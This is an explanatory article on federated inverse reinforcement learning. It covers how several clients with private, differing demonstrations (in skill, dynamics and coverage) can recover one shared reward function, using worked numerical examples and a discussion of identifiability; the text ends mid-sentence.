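# Federated inverse reinforcement learning: recovering one reward function from experts whose data differ and stay apart

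## What is the problem, and what background does it need?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an expert is trying to achieve from a record of what the expert did. It expresses that goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action according to how good it is. In federated IRL, several parties hold records that they will not share, but they want a single reward function that fits all the records.

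Suppose a company runs delivery robots in a hospital, an office tower and a block of flats. In each building, an operator who knows the place has steered the robot by remote control for a few weeks, while the robot logged what it sensed and which commands it received. The logs show patients, employees and residents, so they have to stay in the building where they were recorded. The three operators have dealt with different lifts, crowds and floor plans, and they are not equally good drivers. Still, it seems plausible that they were all trying to do roughly the same thing, which was to deliver parcels quickly without blocking or frightening anybody. The task is to find one θ, the list of adjustable numbers inside a reward function, that explains all three sets of logs without moving the logs.

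These robots are hypothetical, but researchers have similar cases in mind. In *Can Optimal Transport Improve Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning?*, Millard and Baheri (2026) start from household vacuum robots that meet a new layout and self-driving cars in an unfamiliar city. In *Recovering Reward Functions from Distributed Expert Demonstrations via Bi-level Maximum-likelihood Optimization*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues consider phones, vehicles and smart homes. They add that recordings are large and networks are often slow, which is a more mundane reason not to pool the data. The closest real example to the delivery robots may be in *Federated Learning from Demonstration for Active Assistance to Smart Wheelchair Users*, where wheelchair users supply the demonstrations and one shared network learns from camera images and laser readings that stay local.

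Researchers call each building a *client*, meaning a party that holds records locally and takes part in training. They call each recorded run a *demonstration*.

### States, actions and soft-optimal behaviour

A *state* $s$ is everything about the robot's situation that affects what happens next, such as where it is, whether the lift has arrived and who is in the corridor. An *action* $a$ is a command such as "wait" or "turn left". The *dynamics* $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to each possible next state $s'$. Each client $i$ has its own dynamics $P_i$ because buildings differ. For example, a called lift may arrive within a minute in the office tower but take up to five minutes in the flats. A demonstration is a sequence $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$.

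In its simplest form, the reward function $r_\theta(s,a)$ is a weighted sum, $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a)$, where $\phi(s,a)$ lists *features* of the situation and $\theta$ holds one weight for each. The features might be whether a parcel has just arrived, whether another second has passed, and whether a person is within a metre. A neural network can replace the weighted sum, but this has a drawback discussed below.

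A reward $t$ steps ahead gets the weight $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away is worth about 37% of the same reward now. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much discounted reward as possible, while IRL infers a reward function from behaviour.

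To go the other way one needs an assumption about how a reward turns into behaviour. The obvious candidate, that the expert always takes the best action, is a poor model of people. Under it, a single wrong turn has probability zero, and so one slip by an operator rules out every reward function under which it was a slip. Most of the work described here assumes a *soft-optimal policy* instead, the policy that maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness:

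$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big]$$

The bonus $\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$ is the *entropy* of the choice in state $s$. It is zero if the policy always does the same thing there, and log 2, about 0.69, if it tosses a fair coin between two actions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the solution, which for a task without a fixed end satisfies three equations:

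$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q_\theta(s,a) - V_\theta(s)\big)$$

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[V_\theta(s')\big]$$

$$V_\theta(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q_\theta(s,a)$$

Here $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and behaving soft-optimally afterwards, and $V_\theta(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. Replacing the log-sum-exp in the third line with a maximum turns the last two lines into the textbook equations for an exactly optimal policy. To solve for $Q_\theta$ and $V_\theta$, one guesses $V_\theta$, computes $Q_\theta$ from it, computes a new $V_\theta$ from that, and repeats until the values converge.

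The model gives every action some probability, and better actions a higher one, so it can treat an operator's wrong turn as a random mistake. Because the dynamics appear in the second line, the same θ produces a different policy in each building.

### Fitting a reward to demonstrations

A good θ is one whose soft-optimal policy would probably have done what the expert did. That makes the fit a maximum-likelihood problem, in the form that Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, study. One chooses θ to maximise

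$$l(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations. The full log-probability of a demonstration also contains the logarithms of the dynamics, but these do not depend on θ and drop out. The factor $\gamma^t$ makes later actions count for less in the fit. Strictly speaking it also means that $l$ is no longer the logarithm of a proper probability, but the algebra below needs it.

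The gradient of $l$ has a very convenient form, and the reason is a cancellation. By the first equation, $\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) = Q_\theta(s_t,a_t) - V_\theta(s_t)$, and by the second, $Q_\theta(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward at step $t$ plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Add this up along a demonstration and each $V_\theta(s_{t+1})$ enters twice, with a plus sign from step $t$ and a minus sign from step $t+1$. Only the first one survives:

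$$l(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big]$$

The derivative of $V_\theta(s_0)$ is the discounted sum of reward derivatives that the current policy would run up from $s_0$. So

$$\nabla l(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

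For a linear reward, $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$ is the feature list φ, and the gradient is the expert's discounted feature totals minus the current policy's. If the hospital operator's runs contain 12 discounted seconds close to people and the current policy's contain 20, the gradient for that feature's weight is −8, and the next step makes closeness to people less rewarding. The fit is finished when the totals agree. The learned policy then earns exactly as much as the expert under the expert's true reward, as Gleave and Toyer note, provided that reward is a weighted sum of the same features. This holds even if the learned θ is not the true one.

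The cancellation relies on the demonstrations following the same dynamics that the learner uses to compute $V_\theta$. With a finite number of recordings, the match is only approximate. With several buildings, computing each client's gradient requires that client's own $P_i$.

A case small enough to do by hand has one state, one step and two actions. An expert faces the choice a hundred times and takes the better action 73 times. Set the reward of the worse action to 0 and that of the better one to θ. The soft-optimal policy then picks the better action with probability

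$$\pi_\theta(\text{better}) = \frac{e^\theta}{e^\theta + 1}$$

and the gradient is 0.73 minus this probability. Start at θ = 0, where the policy is a coin toss and the gradient is 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23. A step of that size takes θ to 0.23 and the probability to 0.56; the next takes θ to 0.40 and the probability to 0.60. The steps shrink to nothing when the probability reaches 0.73, which happens at θ = log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 0.99. The expert's behaviour therefore implies a reward gap of about 1.

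A gap of 2 would correspond to an expert who picks the better action 88% of the time, and a gap of 3 to about 95%, so the size of the learned reward partly measures how consistent the expert is. Only the gap affects these probabilities, so no number of demonstrations could reveal whether 5 had been added to both rewards. If the expert picked the better action all hundred times, θ would grow without limit, because a larger gap always fits slightly better. Millard and Baheri subtract a penalty on large θ from each client's objective, which prevents this, among other things.

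### Why a reward and not a copied policy

To make a robot behave like the operators, one could skip the reward and train a policy to copy their commands, which is called behaviour cloning. One of its two weaknesses is that it performs poorly with little data. Zeng and colleagues tested several methods using a single expert trajectory from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The cloned policy scored 20, their own IRL method 3,122 and the expert 3,593.

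For the delivery robots, the more important weakness is that a policy is specific to the building where it was learned. A robot can't follow "turn left after the second fire door" in a building with one fire door, but a reward for "arrive soon and keep away from people" still applies there. The robot can work out new behaviour from that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. Millard and Baheri include this in their definition of the problem, requiring that the shared reward also produce good behaviour in environments that no client has seen.

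How well this works in practice is less clear than the argument suggests. Zeng and colleagues learned a reward from one demonstration by a simulated four-legged robot, then used it to train a new policy on a disabled version of the robot with different dynamics. They chose a reward that depends only on the state, reasoning that such rewards depend less on the original environment's dynamics. The new policy scored 188, compared with 320 for a policy trained on the true reward. This was the best result of the four methods they compared. The worst was −1, from IQ-Learn, which imitates well in the original environment but recovers the reward only indirectly. In a companion test, they transferred the demonstration itself to the disabled robot and learned the reward there, which raised the score to 222. These results suggest that a learned reward preserves a good part of what the expert wanted,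 though somewhat less than the original demonstration does. Federated clients cannot share their demonstrations, so they have to rely on the learned reward.

### A problem inside a problem

Learning a reward takes more computation than copying a policy. Evaluating $l(\theta)$ at a single value of θ requires $\pi_\theta$, and finding $\pi_\theta$ is a complete reinforcement-learning problem. Reward learning is therefore a *bi-level problem*, an optimisation whose objective depends on the solution of another optimisation. The upper level adjusts θ to fit the demonstrations, and the lower level finds the soft-optimal policy for the current θ.

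Older algorithms solve the lower level again after every change to θ. That is manageable when the states fit in a table, but it takes a great deal of computation for a robot with many joints. Zeng and colleagues alternate between improving the policy once and taking one gradient step on θ, so the policy is always slightly out of date. They prove that this still reaches a *stationary point*, a θ at which the gradient is zero. If the reward is linear, the likelihood is concave and any stationary point is a best fit, but this isn't guaranteed if the reward is a neural network.

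In standard federated learning, each client improves one set of parameters directly on its own data. An IRL client in mid-training instead has a partly fitted reward and a partly fitted policy, each of which depends on the other. Jiang and colleagues argue that applying the usual federated procedure to this pair without changes may fail to converge, and much of their method is meant to address this problem.

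### The joint objective and federated averaging

With $N$ clients, write $l_i(\theta)$ for the likelihood of client $i$'s demonstrations $\mathcal{D}_i$ under the soft-optimal policy for client $i$'s dynamics. The joint objective is the plain average:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} l_i(\theta)$$

This objective has a single θ. Jiang and colleagues use it and explicitly state the assumption behind it, that all the experts follow the same underlying reward, though perhaps with different levels of skill. They also assume common dynamics, while Millard and Baheri let the dynamics differ. The formula gives each client equal weight, however many recordings it holds. Weighting clients by the size of their data sets would instead make every recording count equally.

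The gradient of $L$ is the average of the clients' gradients, so at the joint optimum the mismatches between experts and policies average to zero, but they need not be zero for any one client. A robot fitted by maximising $L$ may still keep too far from people for the hospital operator and too close for the flats.

In the two-action example, suppose the first client's expert picks the better action 73% of the time and the second's picks it 88% of the time. Fitted separately, the clients would get gaps of 0.99 and 1.99. The joint optimum is the θ at which the policy picks the better action 80.5% of the time, the average of the two rates, which gives a gap of 1.42. This overstates how consistently the first expert picks the better action and understates it for the second.

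If the demonstrations were all on one computer, we could just follow the gradient of $L$. *Federated averaging* approximates this without moving the data. One round works as follows.

1. A server sends the current θ to every client.
2. Each client takes $T$ gradient steps on its own objective $l_i$, using only its own data. These are the *local steps*.
3. Each client sends its new parameters back. The recordings stay put.
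4. The server averages the parameters, and the average becomes the θ for the next round.

Clients take more than one step per round to reduce communication. After $M$ rounds, each client has taken $M \times T$ steps but communicated only $M$ times. Jiang and colleagues use 200 rounds of 5 local steps in their main experiments. Keeping the recordings local removes the most direct threat to privacy, but the parameters can still leak information about the recordings, and Jiang and colleagues say their method gives no formal privacy guarantee.

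In the two-action example with $T = 2$ local steps per round, both clients start from θ = 0. The first moves to 0.23 and then 0.40, and the second moves to 0.38 and then 0.67. The server averages the results to 0.53 and sends that out. With one local step per round, the procedure would be the same as following the gradient of $L$ and would end at 1.42. If each client instead trained to its own optimum before every averaging, the server would get 0.99 and 1.99 each time and settle on 1.49. The difference between 1.42 and 1.49 comes from *client drift*, the movement of local models towards their own optima between averagings. The difference is small here because the two experts are similar.

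There would be no lasting discrepancy if the clients' data were *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed). Independent means that one demonstration carries no information about which others turn up. Identically distributed means that all of them come from the same source with the same probabilities. If someone shuffled all the recordings from the three buildings and dealt them out, each client would hold a smaller sample of the same mixture. The local optima would then differ only by chance, and more recordings would shrink the differences. But in practice the hospital has only hospital runs by its own operator, and ten times as many would only show more precisely how the hospital differs. Such data are *non-i.i.d.*, and they can differ in the expert's skill, the dynamics or the aims, with quite different consequences.

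### Where the idea comes from

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three early algorithms for recovering a reward from optimal behaviour. They also described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set is large and always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. They called this problem degeneracy and suggested addressing it by choosing the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from the alternatives.

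*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) replaced that heuristic with a probability model. In its basic form, the probability of a whole trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This is harmless when actions have certain outcomes. Gleave and Toyer show that when outcomes are random, the obvious extension of the formula favours gambling, because a high enough reward can outweigh the improbability of getting it. Suppose a safe corridor yields a total reward of 5, and a shortcut yields 12 one time in a hundred and −50 otherwise. The formula adds the log-probability of the lucky outcome, log 0.01 or about −4.6, to its reward of 12, which leaves 7.4. This makes the lucky shortcut about eleven times as probable as the safe corridor, even though taking the shortcut is a much worse choice on average. Ziebart later corrected this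 with *causal* entropy, which counts the randomness in the agent's choices but not in the world. The soft-optimal policy defined above is the corrected version. Millard and Baheri still state the older trajectory formula for their clients, some of which are simulated robots that slip at random. The slip rate is at most 10%, so the bias there is probably modest.

Federated averaging came from a different community. McMahan and colleagues published it in 2017 in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* as a way to train neural networks on data spread over many devices.

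Researchers began combining the two lines of work around 2021, at first mostly for particular applications. That year, Banerjee, Bouzefrane and Abane used federated IRL in a blockchain system for identity management. Liu and Zhu (2022), in *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems*, studied a closely related problem, in which a group of learners holds the demonstrations of several interacting experts and recovers both rewards and constraints through occasional communication. Gong, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Smart ICUs with Differential Privacy*, applied federated IRL to intensive-care data from several hospitals, and Hassan and colleagues applied it to satellite networks in 2024. Work on the general problem, by Jiang and colleagues and by Millard and Baheri, is more recent.

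The literature on federated IRL is small. Millard and Baheri cite three earlier papers on federated and distributed IRL, and Jiang and colleagues, who also include methods that only imitate the experts, find about eight. Few of these results have been independently replicated, and for many questions the best available evidence comes from work on either federated learning or IRL alone.

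## In what ways can the clients' demonstrations differ?

The term "non-i.i.d." means only that the clients' recordings are not independent draws from one common source. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, lists several ways the data can differ. Clients may hold very different amounts of data, their labels may occur in different proportions, or they may attach different labels to the same input. A later survey, *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024), divides the cases by whether the labels or the attributes of the inputs differ.

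Both taxonomies are for supervised learning, where a model predicts a label from an input. In IRL, the input would be a state and the label would be the action the expert took there. Suppose the operator in the office tower waits for the lift, while the operator in the flats, in the same situation, sends the robot up the ramp. The lift in the flats may be slower (a difference in dynamics), the operator there may have failed to notice that it was about to arrive (a difference in skill), or the residents may want robots kept out of it (a difference in reward). A supervised taxonomy puts all three under "same input, different label", although only a difference in reward means that there is no common reward to find.

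With the amount of data and the states visited, that makes five differences to keep apart.

### Amount of data and states visited

If clients differ only in how many recordings they hold, they share a common reward, but those with few recordings estimate it poorly. For example, if an expert picks the better of two actions 73% of the time, the implied reward gap is about 1. An estimate of that gap has a standard error of about 0.07 from a thousand choices but about 0.7 from ten, which makes the second estimate nearly useless. A plain average would still give the two estimates equal weight.

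Jiang and colleagues assume that every client has the same number of trajectories, so they don't need to decide how to weight clients. They also argue that unequal amounts matter little in practice, because a single trajectory can be enough to recover a good reward. Their evidence comes from experiments with simulated robots and competent demonstrators, so the argument may not hold for human operators who make mistakes. Neither they nor Millard and Baheri test it by giving some clients more data than others. Millard and Baheri do test "weak" clients, but these stop training early rather than having less data.

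Clients can also share a reward but visit different states, in which case each client can learn only part of the reward. Suppose only the hospital has beds on wheels, and its recordings imply a weight of −3 on coming close to one. In the other two buildings, neither the expert nor the learner's policy encounters a bed, so the gradient for that weight is zero and the weight stays at its starting value, say 0. Averaging the three separately fitted rewards gives a weight of −1, as though two of the operators had been indifferent to beds. Maximising the joint objective avoids this because the clients without beds contribute nothing to that part of the gradient, so the hospital's data alone determine the weight.

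A state may also be missing from the recordings because the expert avoided it, in which case the fit should lower its reward. With few recordings, it is hard to tell avoidance from chance. Millard and Baheri found that when clients trained alone in small grid worlds, several learned rewards that made obstacles attractive, which they attribute to limited coverage. They also report that their merged reward becomes too smooth where demonstrations are sparse. However, they did not vary coverage on its own, because their clients' grids had different obstacles, which change both where an agent can go and where it does go.

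### Dynamics

Millard and Baheri varied the dynamics between clients and kept the states, actions and true reward the same. In the grid worlds, the obstacles and the chance of slipping vary. In a pendulum-balancing task with six clients, gravity rises by 0.2 m/s² from each client to the next and the torque limit rises by 10% of its base value. The first and last pendulums therefore differ by about a tenth in gravity and by half the base value in torque limit. Millard and Baheri describe this variation as mild.

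Clients with different dynamics can still share one reward, but a client can recover it only by using its own dynamics. The operator in the flats who takes the ramp may just be avoiding a five-minute wait for the lift. If the learner computes that client's policy as though the lift came within a minute, the fitted reward will wrongly include a dislike of lifts. Jiang and colleagues assume the same dynamics for all clients, so their experiments cannot show how much this error matters. Differing dynamics can also be useful, since behaviour in a second environment may rule out rewards that fit behaviour in the first.

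### Skill, with three actions

Jiang and colleagues vary the demonstrators' skill. Each client holds demonstrations from one pre-trained agent, and the agents have reached different levels of expertise at the same task. They share a reward by construction, but it is less obvious that fitting a single θ will find it. A small example shows why, using numbers calculated for illustration, not published results.

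The usual way to model skill is to give expert $i$ a *rationality* $\beta_i$ and let

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\, Q(s,a)\big)$$

At $\beta_i = 0$ the expert picks at random, and as $\beta_i$ grows the expert picks the best action more reliably. The soft-optimal policy used so far has $\beta = 1$. For a single choice, $Q$ equals the reward. Suppose three actions have true rewards 0, 1 and 2, and two experts, with rationality 0.5 and 3, choose equally often.

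| | Chooses reward 0 | Chooses reward 1 | Chooses reward 2 | Fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic expert (β = 0.5) | 18.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Consistent expert (β = 3) | 0.2% | 4.7% | 95.0% | 0, 3, 6 |
| Both experts' choices, pooled | 9.4% | 17.7% | 72.8% | 0, 0.63, 2.04 |
| Average of the two separate fits | | | | 0, 1.75, 3.5 |

Fitting each expert separately gives the true rewards multiplied by that expert's rationality. The average of the two fits is 1.75 × (0, 1, 2), so the two gaps between rewards are still equal. Pooling the choices before fitting gives gaps of 0.63 and 1.41, which keeps the actions in the right order but makes the second gap more than twice as large as the first. The erratic expert makes almost 99% of the choices of the worst action, so the lower gap is close to that expert's 0.5. The consistent expert has more influence on the upper gap.

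The distortion does no harm if the robot only has to pick the best of these three actions, but it matters when the robot has to weigh outcomes against each other. Under the true rewards, a gamble between the best and worst actions is better than the middle action only if the chance of getting the best one is more than 50%, whereas under the pooled rewards a 31% chance is enough.

Maximising the joint objective $L(\theta)$ is equivalent to pooling the data here, because both clients face the same choice and share one θ. An algorithm that reaches the joint optimum exactly will therefore return the distorted gaps, while averaging separate fits avoids them. Separate fitting works in this case because both experts make purely random errors around the same reward and each has supplied enough data for a good fit alone, so this isn't a general argument for it. The consistent expert also supplies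 six sevenths of the average's scale.

As in the two-action example, the scale of a fitted reward reflects how consistently the expert acts. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) show this for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They write the randomness as a temperature τ, the inverse of rationality, and behaviour depends only on the ratio of reward to temperature. If θ and τ explain the choices, so do $k\theta$ and $k\tau$ for any positive $k$. A careful player with little at stake therefore behaves like a careless one with a lot at stake. They fix the length of θ in advance, which makes both quantities recoverable if the features meet a certain condition and play is not uniformly random. If the chosen length is wrong, the estimated temperature is off by the same factor, but the direction of θ, meaning the relative importance of the features,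 is still right.

Jiang and colleagues do not estimate rationality. They expect one soft-optimal policy to explain all the experts, but in the three-action example no θ reproduces both rows of choices. They judge the result by how much true reward the learned policy collects in the original environment. This is a sensible test of usefulness, but a reward whose values are in the right order and wrongly spaced could pass it.

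### Estimating skill along with the reward

If skill differs, one can treat it as something else to infer. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each demonstrator two kinds of imperfection. The first is a rationality $\beta_i$, as above, which they call precision. The second is a bias $\epsilon_i$, a persistent error about the reward, so that demonstrator $i$ acts as though the weights were $\theta + \epsilon_i$. They then choose θ and all the $\beta_i$ and $\epsilon_i$ together to maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. The gradient for the shared weights is

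$$\nabla_\theta = \sum_i \beta_i \big(\mu_{\mathcal{D}_i} - \mu_{\pi_i}\big)$$

where $\mu_{\mathcal{D}_i}$ stands for the discounted feature totals in demonstrator $i$'s recordings and $\mu_{\pi_i}$ for those of the policy the model currently ascribes to that demonstrator. It is the ordinary IRL gradient with each demonstrator weighted by precision. The precision itself falls when the modelled policy earns more than the demonstrations do, under the reward that the demonstrator is supposed to perceive.

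In the three-action example with the biases set to zero, this recovers rewards in the proportion 0 : 1 : 2 and finds one expert six times as consistent as the other. It would also suit federated training because the gradient is a sum over demonstrators, so a client could keep its own $\beta_i$ and $\epsilon_i$ locally and share only θ.

Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that ordinary IRL on pooled data can do no better than the average demonstrator. If each demonstrator contributes the same number of trajectories, the fitted policy earns exactly the mean of what they earn. In the example that is 1.63, between 1.32 for the erratic expert and 1.95 for the consistent one. The result applies to the soft-optimal policy, which keeps making mistakes at the rate it has learned. A robot that always took the highest-scoring action would earn 2. The limit therefore matters most when the demonstrators' errors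 are so systematic that the wrong action scores highest.

Beliaev and Pedarsani's experiments fit this reading. In a grid world with five imperfect demonstrators, their method improved on standard IRL by an average of 30.3% across 121 combinations of precision and bias, and it helped most when demonstrators were precise but biased. On Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, with imprecise and biased demonstrators, it reached 128% of the best demonstrator's return, compared with 68% for IQ-Learn, the method it builds on. On two Atari games, with recordings of human players added to those of a trained agent, its advantage over IQ-Learn averaged 17%. On the one-legged Hopper robot, however, a mixture of one good, one middling and one very poor trajectory still gave worse results than the good trajectory alone. Outside the grid world, they tested only the policy and did not check whether the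 reward was right.

Maximising the likelihood does not guarantee recovering the true shared reward θ, because other values of θ maximise it too. Subtracting any vector from θ and adding it to every demonstrator's bias $\epsilon_i$ leaves all predictions unchanged. The shared reward could even be zero, with the individual biases accounting for all the demonstrated behaviour. A penalty on large biases discourages this. It favours a shared reward near the middle of what the demonstrators seem to want, so an error common to all of them ends up in θ.

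One number per person may also describe skill too crudely, because an operator can be careful about people but not about time. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot asks a demonstrator to give new demonstrations while attending to particular features. The model assigns high rationality to those features and low rationality to the rest, and it assumes that the same reward underlies the old and new demonstrations.

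### Bounding mistakes without modelling them

An expert can choose consistently and still choose badly. Suppose one demonstrator picks the better of two actions 95% of the time and another always picks the worse. When their data are pooled, the better action accounts for 47.5% of the choices, so IRL ranks it second. Estimating each demonstrator's rationality, without bias terms, does not help. The likelihood is higher if the model treats the second demonstrator as perfect and the first as choosing at random (a log-likelihood of −0.69 per pair of choices, one from each demonstrator) than if it treats the first as 95% accurate and the second as choosing at random (−0.89). If the model also allows for biases, it can fit the data with either action ranked first, so the choices alone are not enough to determine which demonstrator is right.

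Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, supply the missing information from outside. For each demonstrator they require a declared bound $b_i$ on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. They then keep every reward $r$ that respects all the bounds:

$$\max_{d}\, r^\top d - r^\top d_i \le b_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

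Here $d_i$ is the discounted share of time that demonstrator $i$ spends on each state and action, and the maximum is over all behaviour that the dynamics allow. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes their scale. In the two-action case, if the declared bound is 0.05 for the first demonstrator and 1 for the second, the second bound excludes no rewards, but the first excludes every reward that puts the worse action ahead by more than about 0.05. Those rewards stay excluded however many bad demonstrators with a bound of 1 are added. Kim and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that maximum-entropy IRL with a fixed rationality for each demonstrator can rank the wrong action first, however good the best demonstrator is, if there are enough bad ones.

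*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) had shown that adding imperfect experts of known quality to one optimal expert can shrink the set of compatible rewards considerably, though the estimation problem becomes statistically harder. Kim and colleagues do not need an optimal expert. Each new demonstrator can shrink their set of compatible rewards but never enlarge it. They prove that if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and has small bounds, then behaviour that is optimal under the true reward is nearly optimal under every remaining reward. The same holds when no demonstrator is close to optimal, if their combined coverage is broad enough that every seriously wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's bound.

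They illustrate the second guarantee with a 20 × 20 grid containing 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knows one shortcut and otherwise walks. When the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the shortfall of optimal behaviour under the learned reward dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550. Maximum-entropy IRL gave every demonstrator the same rationality here, so the experiment is weak evidence of how Beliaev and Pedarsani's method would have done. They found a similar pattern with a small language model and five demonstrators who could each use one arithmetic tool correctly. The learned model scored the fully correct answer above a slightly wrong one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum-entropy IRL, which is worse than guessing.

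The drawback is that someone has to know the bounds. A bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward, one that is too loose excludes very little, and the coverage guarantee requires bounds that are nearly exact. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. Even correct bounds leave some useless rewards in the set, including one that assigns everything the same value, so Kim and colleagues pick the reward that most separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy assumed to be much worse.

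### The reward itself

In Beliaev and Pedarsani's model, a demonstrator with a bias $\epsilon_i$ behaves exactly like one who has a different reward. For example, the operator in the flats might always keep the robot two metres away from people when one metre would be enough. The operator may be too cautious, or the residents may prefer the extra distance, and the recordings would be identical in both cases. Calling $\epsilon_i$ an error therefore assumes that a common reward exists.

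If the experts want different things, there is no common θ to recover, although $L(\theta)$ may still have a maximum and a server can still compute an average. Jiang and colleagues and Millard and Baheri both exclude this case by assumption, so their results do not apply to it. In federated reinforcement learning, by contrast, each client already has its reward and needs only a policy. *FedGuide* (2026) allows the dynamics, rewards and starting states all to differ between clients, so it lets each client keep its own policy instead of fitting one for everybody.

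## Do several experts pin down a reward better than one?

Suppose that the experts do share one reward, that each of them behaves soft-optimally, and that every client has enough recordings to know its expert's policy exactly. A client working alone still cannot determine the reward. Rearranging the equations for a soft-optimal policy gives

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

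The recordings supply π and $P$, but nobody observes $V$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that any function $v$ over states can take its place:

$$r_v(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

(If the entropy bonus has a weight λ, the first term becomes λ log π.) We can check that $\pi$ is soft-optimal for $r_v$ by computing $Q$ with $r_v$ as the reward and $v$ as the value function. The next-state terms cancel, leaving $Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. The log-sum-exp of this over actions is $v(s)$, because the probabilities sum to 1. So $v$ is the value function for $r_v$, and the soft-optimal policy is $\exp(Q - v) = \pi$.

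Counting gives the same answer. With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy provides only 300 independent numbers, since the fourth probability in each state follows from the other three. That leaves 100 numbers free, one value of $v$ for each state.

Setting $v = 0$ gives $r = \log \pi$, a reward for doing whatever the expert usually does. Its soft-optimal policy is π under any dynamics, so a robot trained on this reward in a new building would repeat the operator's old habits, just as if it had cloned the policy. The case for learning a reward therefore depends on being able to rule out rewards like this one.

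The added part, $v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$, is called *potential shaping*, after a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. It adds $v$ at the current state and subtracts the discounted average of $v$ over possible next states. Over a whole trajectory these terms cancel on average, except for $v(s_0)$, which no action can influence. The subtracted average depends on $P$, so the same numbers no longer cancel in a building with other dynamics. A reward that could depend on the actual next state would avoid this, because it could subtract the discounted $v$ of the state the robot reached. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for one fixed set of dynamics, behaviour reveals every difference between rewards except shaping terms and changes in situations that never arise.

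### The rank condition

A second expert helps if the two clients' dynamics permit different shaping terms. Both experts have the same reward, so it must satisfy the formula for each of them, with unknown value functions $v_1$ and $v_2$. Setting the two expressions equal gives, for every state and action,

$$\Big[v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} P_1(s' \mid s,a)\, v_1(s')\Big] - \Big[v_2(s) - \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} P_2(s' \mid s,a)\, v_2(s')\Big] = \log \frac{\pi_2(a \mid s)}{\pi_1(a \mid s)}$$

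The right-hand side is known. The left-hand side is linear in the $2|\mathcal{S}|$ unknown values, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. Write $P_{i,a}$ for the matrix of client $i$'s transition probabilities under action $a$, and stack the coefficients for all the actions:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 P_{1,a_1} & I - \gamma_2 P_{2,a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 P_{1,a_k} & I - \gamma_2 P_{2,a_k} \end{pmatrix}$$

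(The minus sign on the second half does not affect the rank.) Adding a constant to the reward never changes anyone's behaviour, so one direction always stays undetermined and the rank can be at most $2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$. If it reaches that number, the equations fix $v_1$ up to a constant, and hence the reward too. If it is lower, some other shaping term is harmless under both clients' dynamics, and no amount of data will expose it. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore conclude that two experts identify the reward up to a constant exactly when

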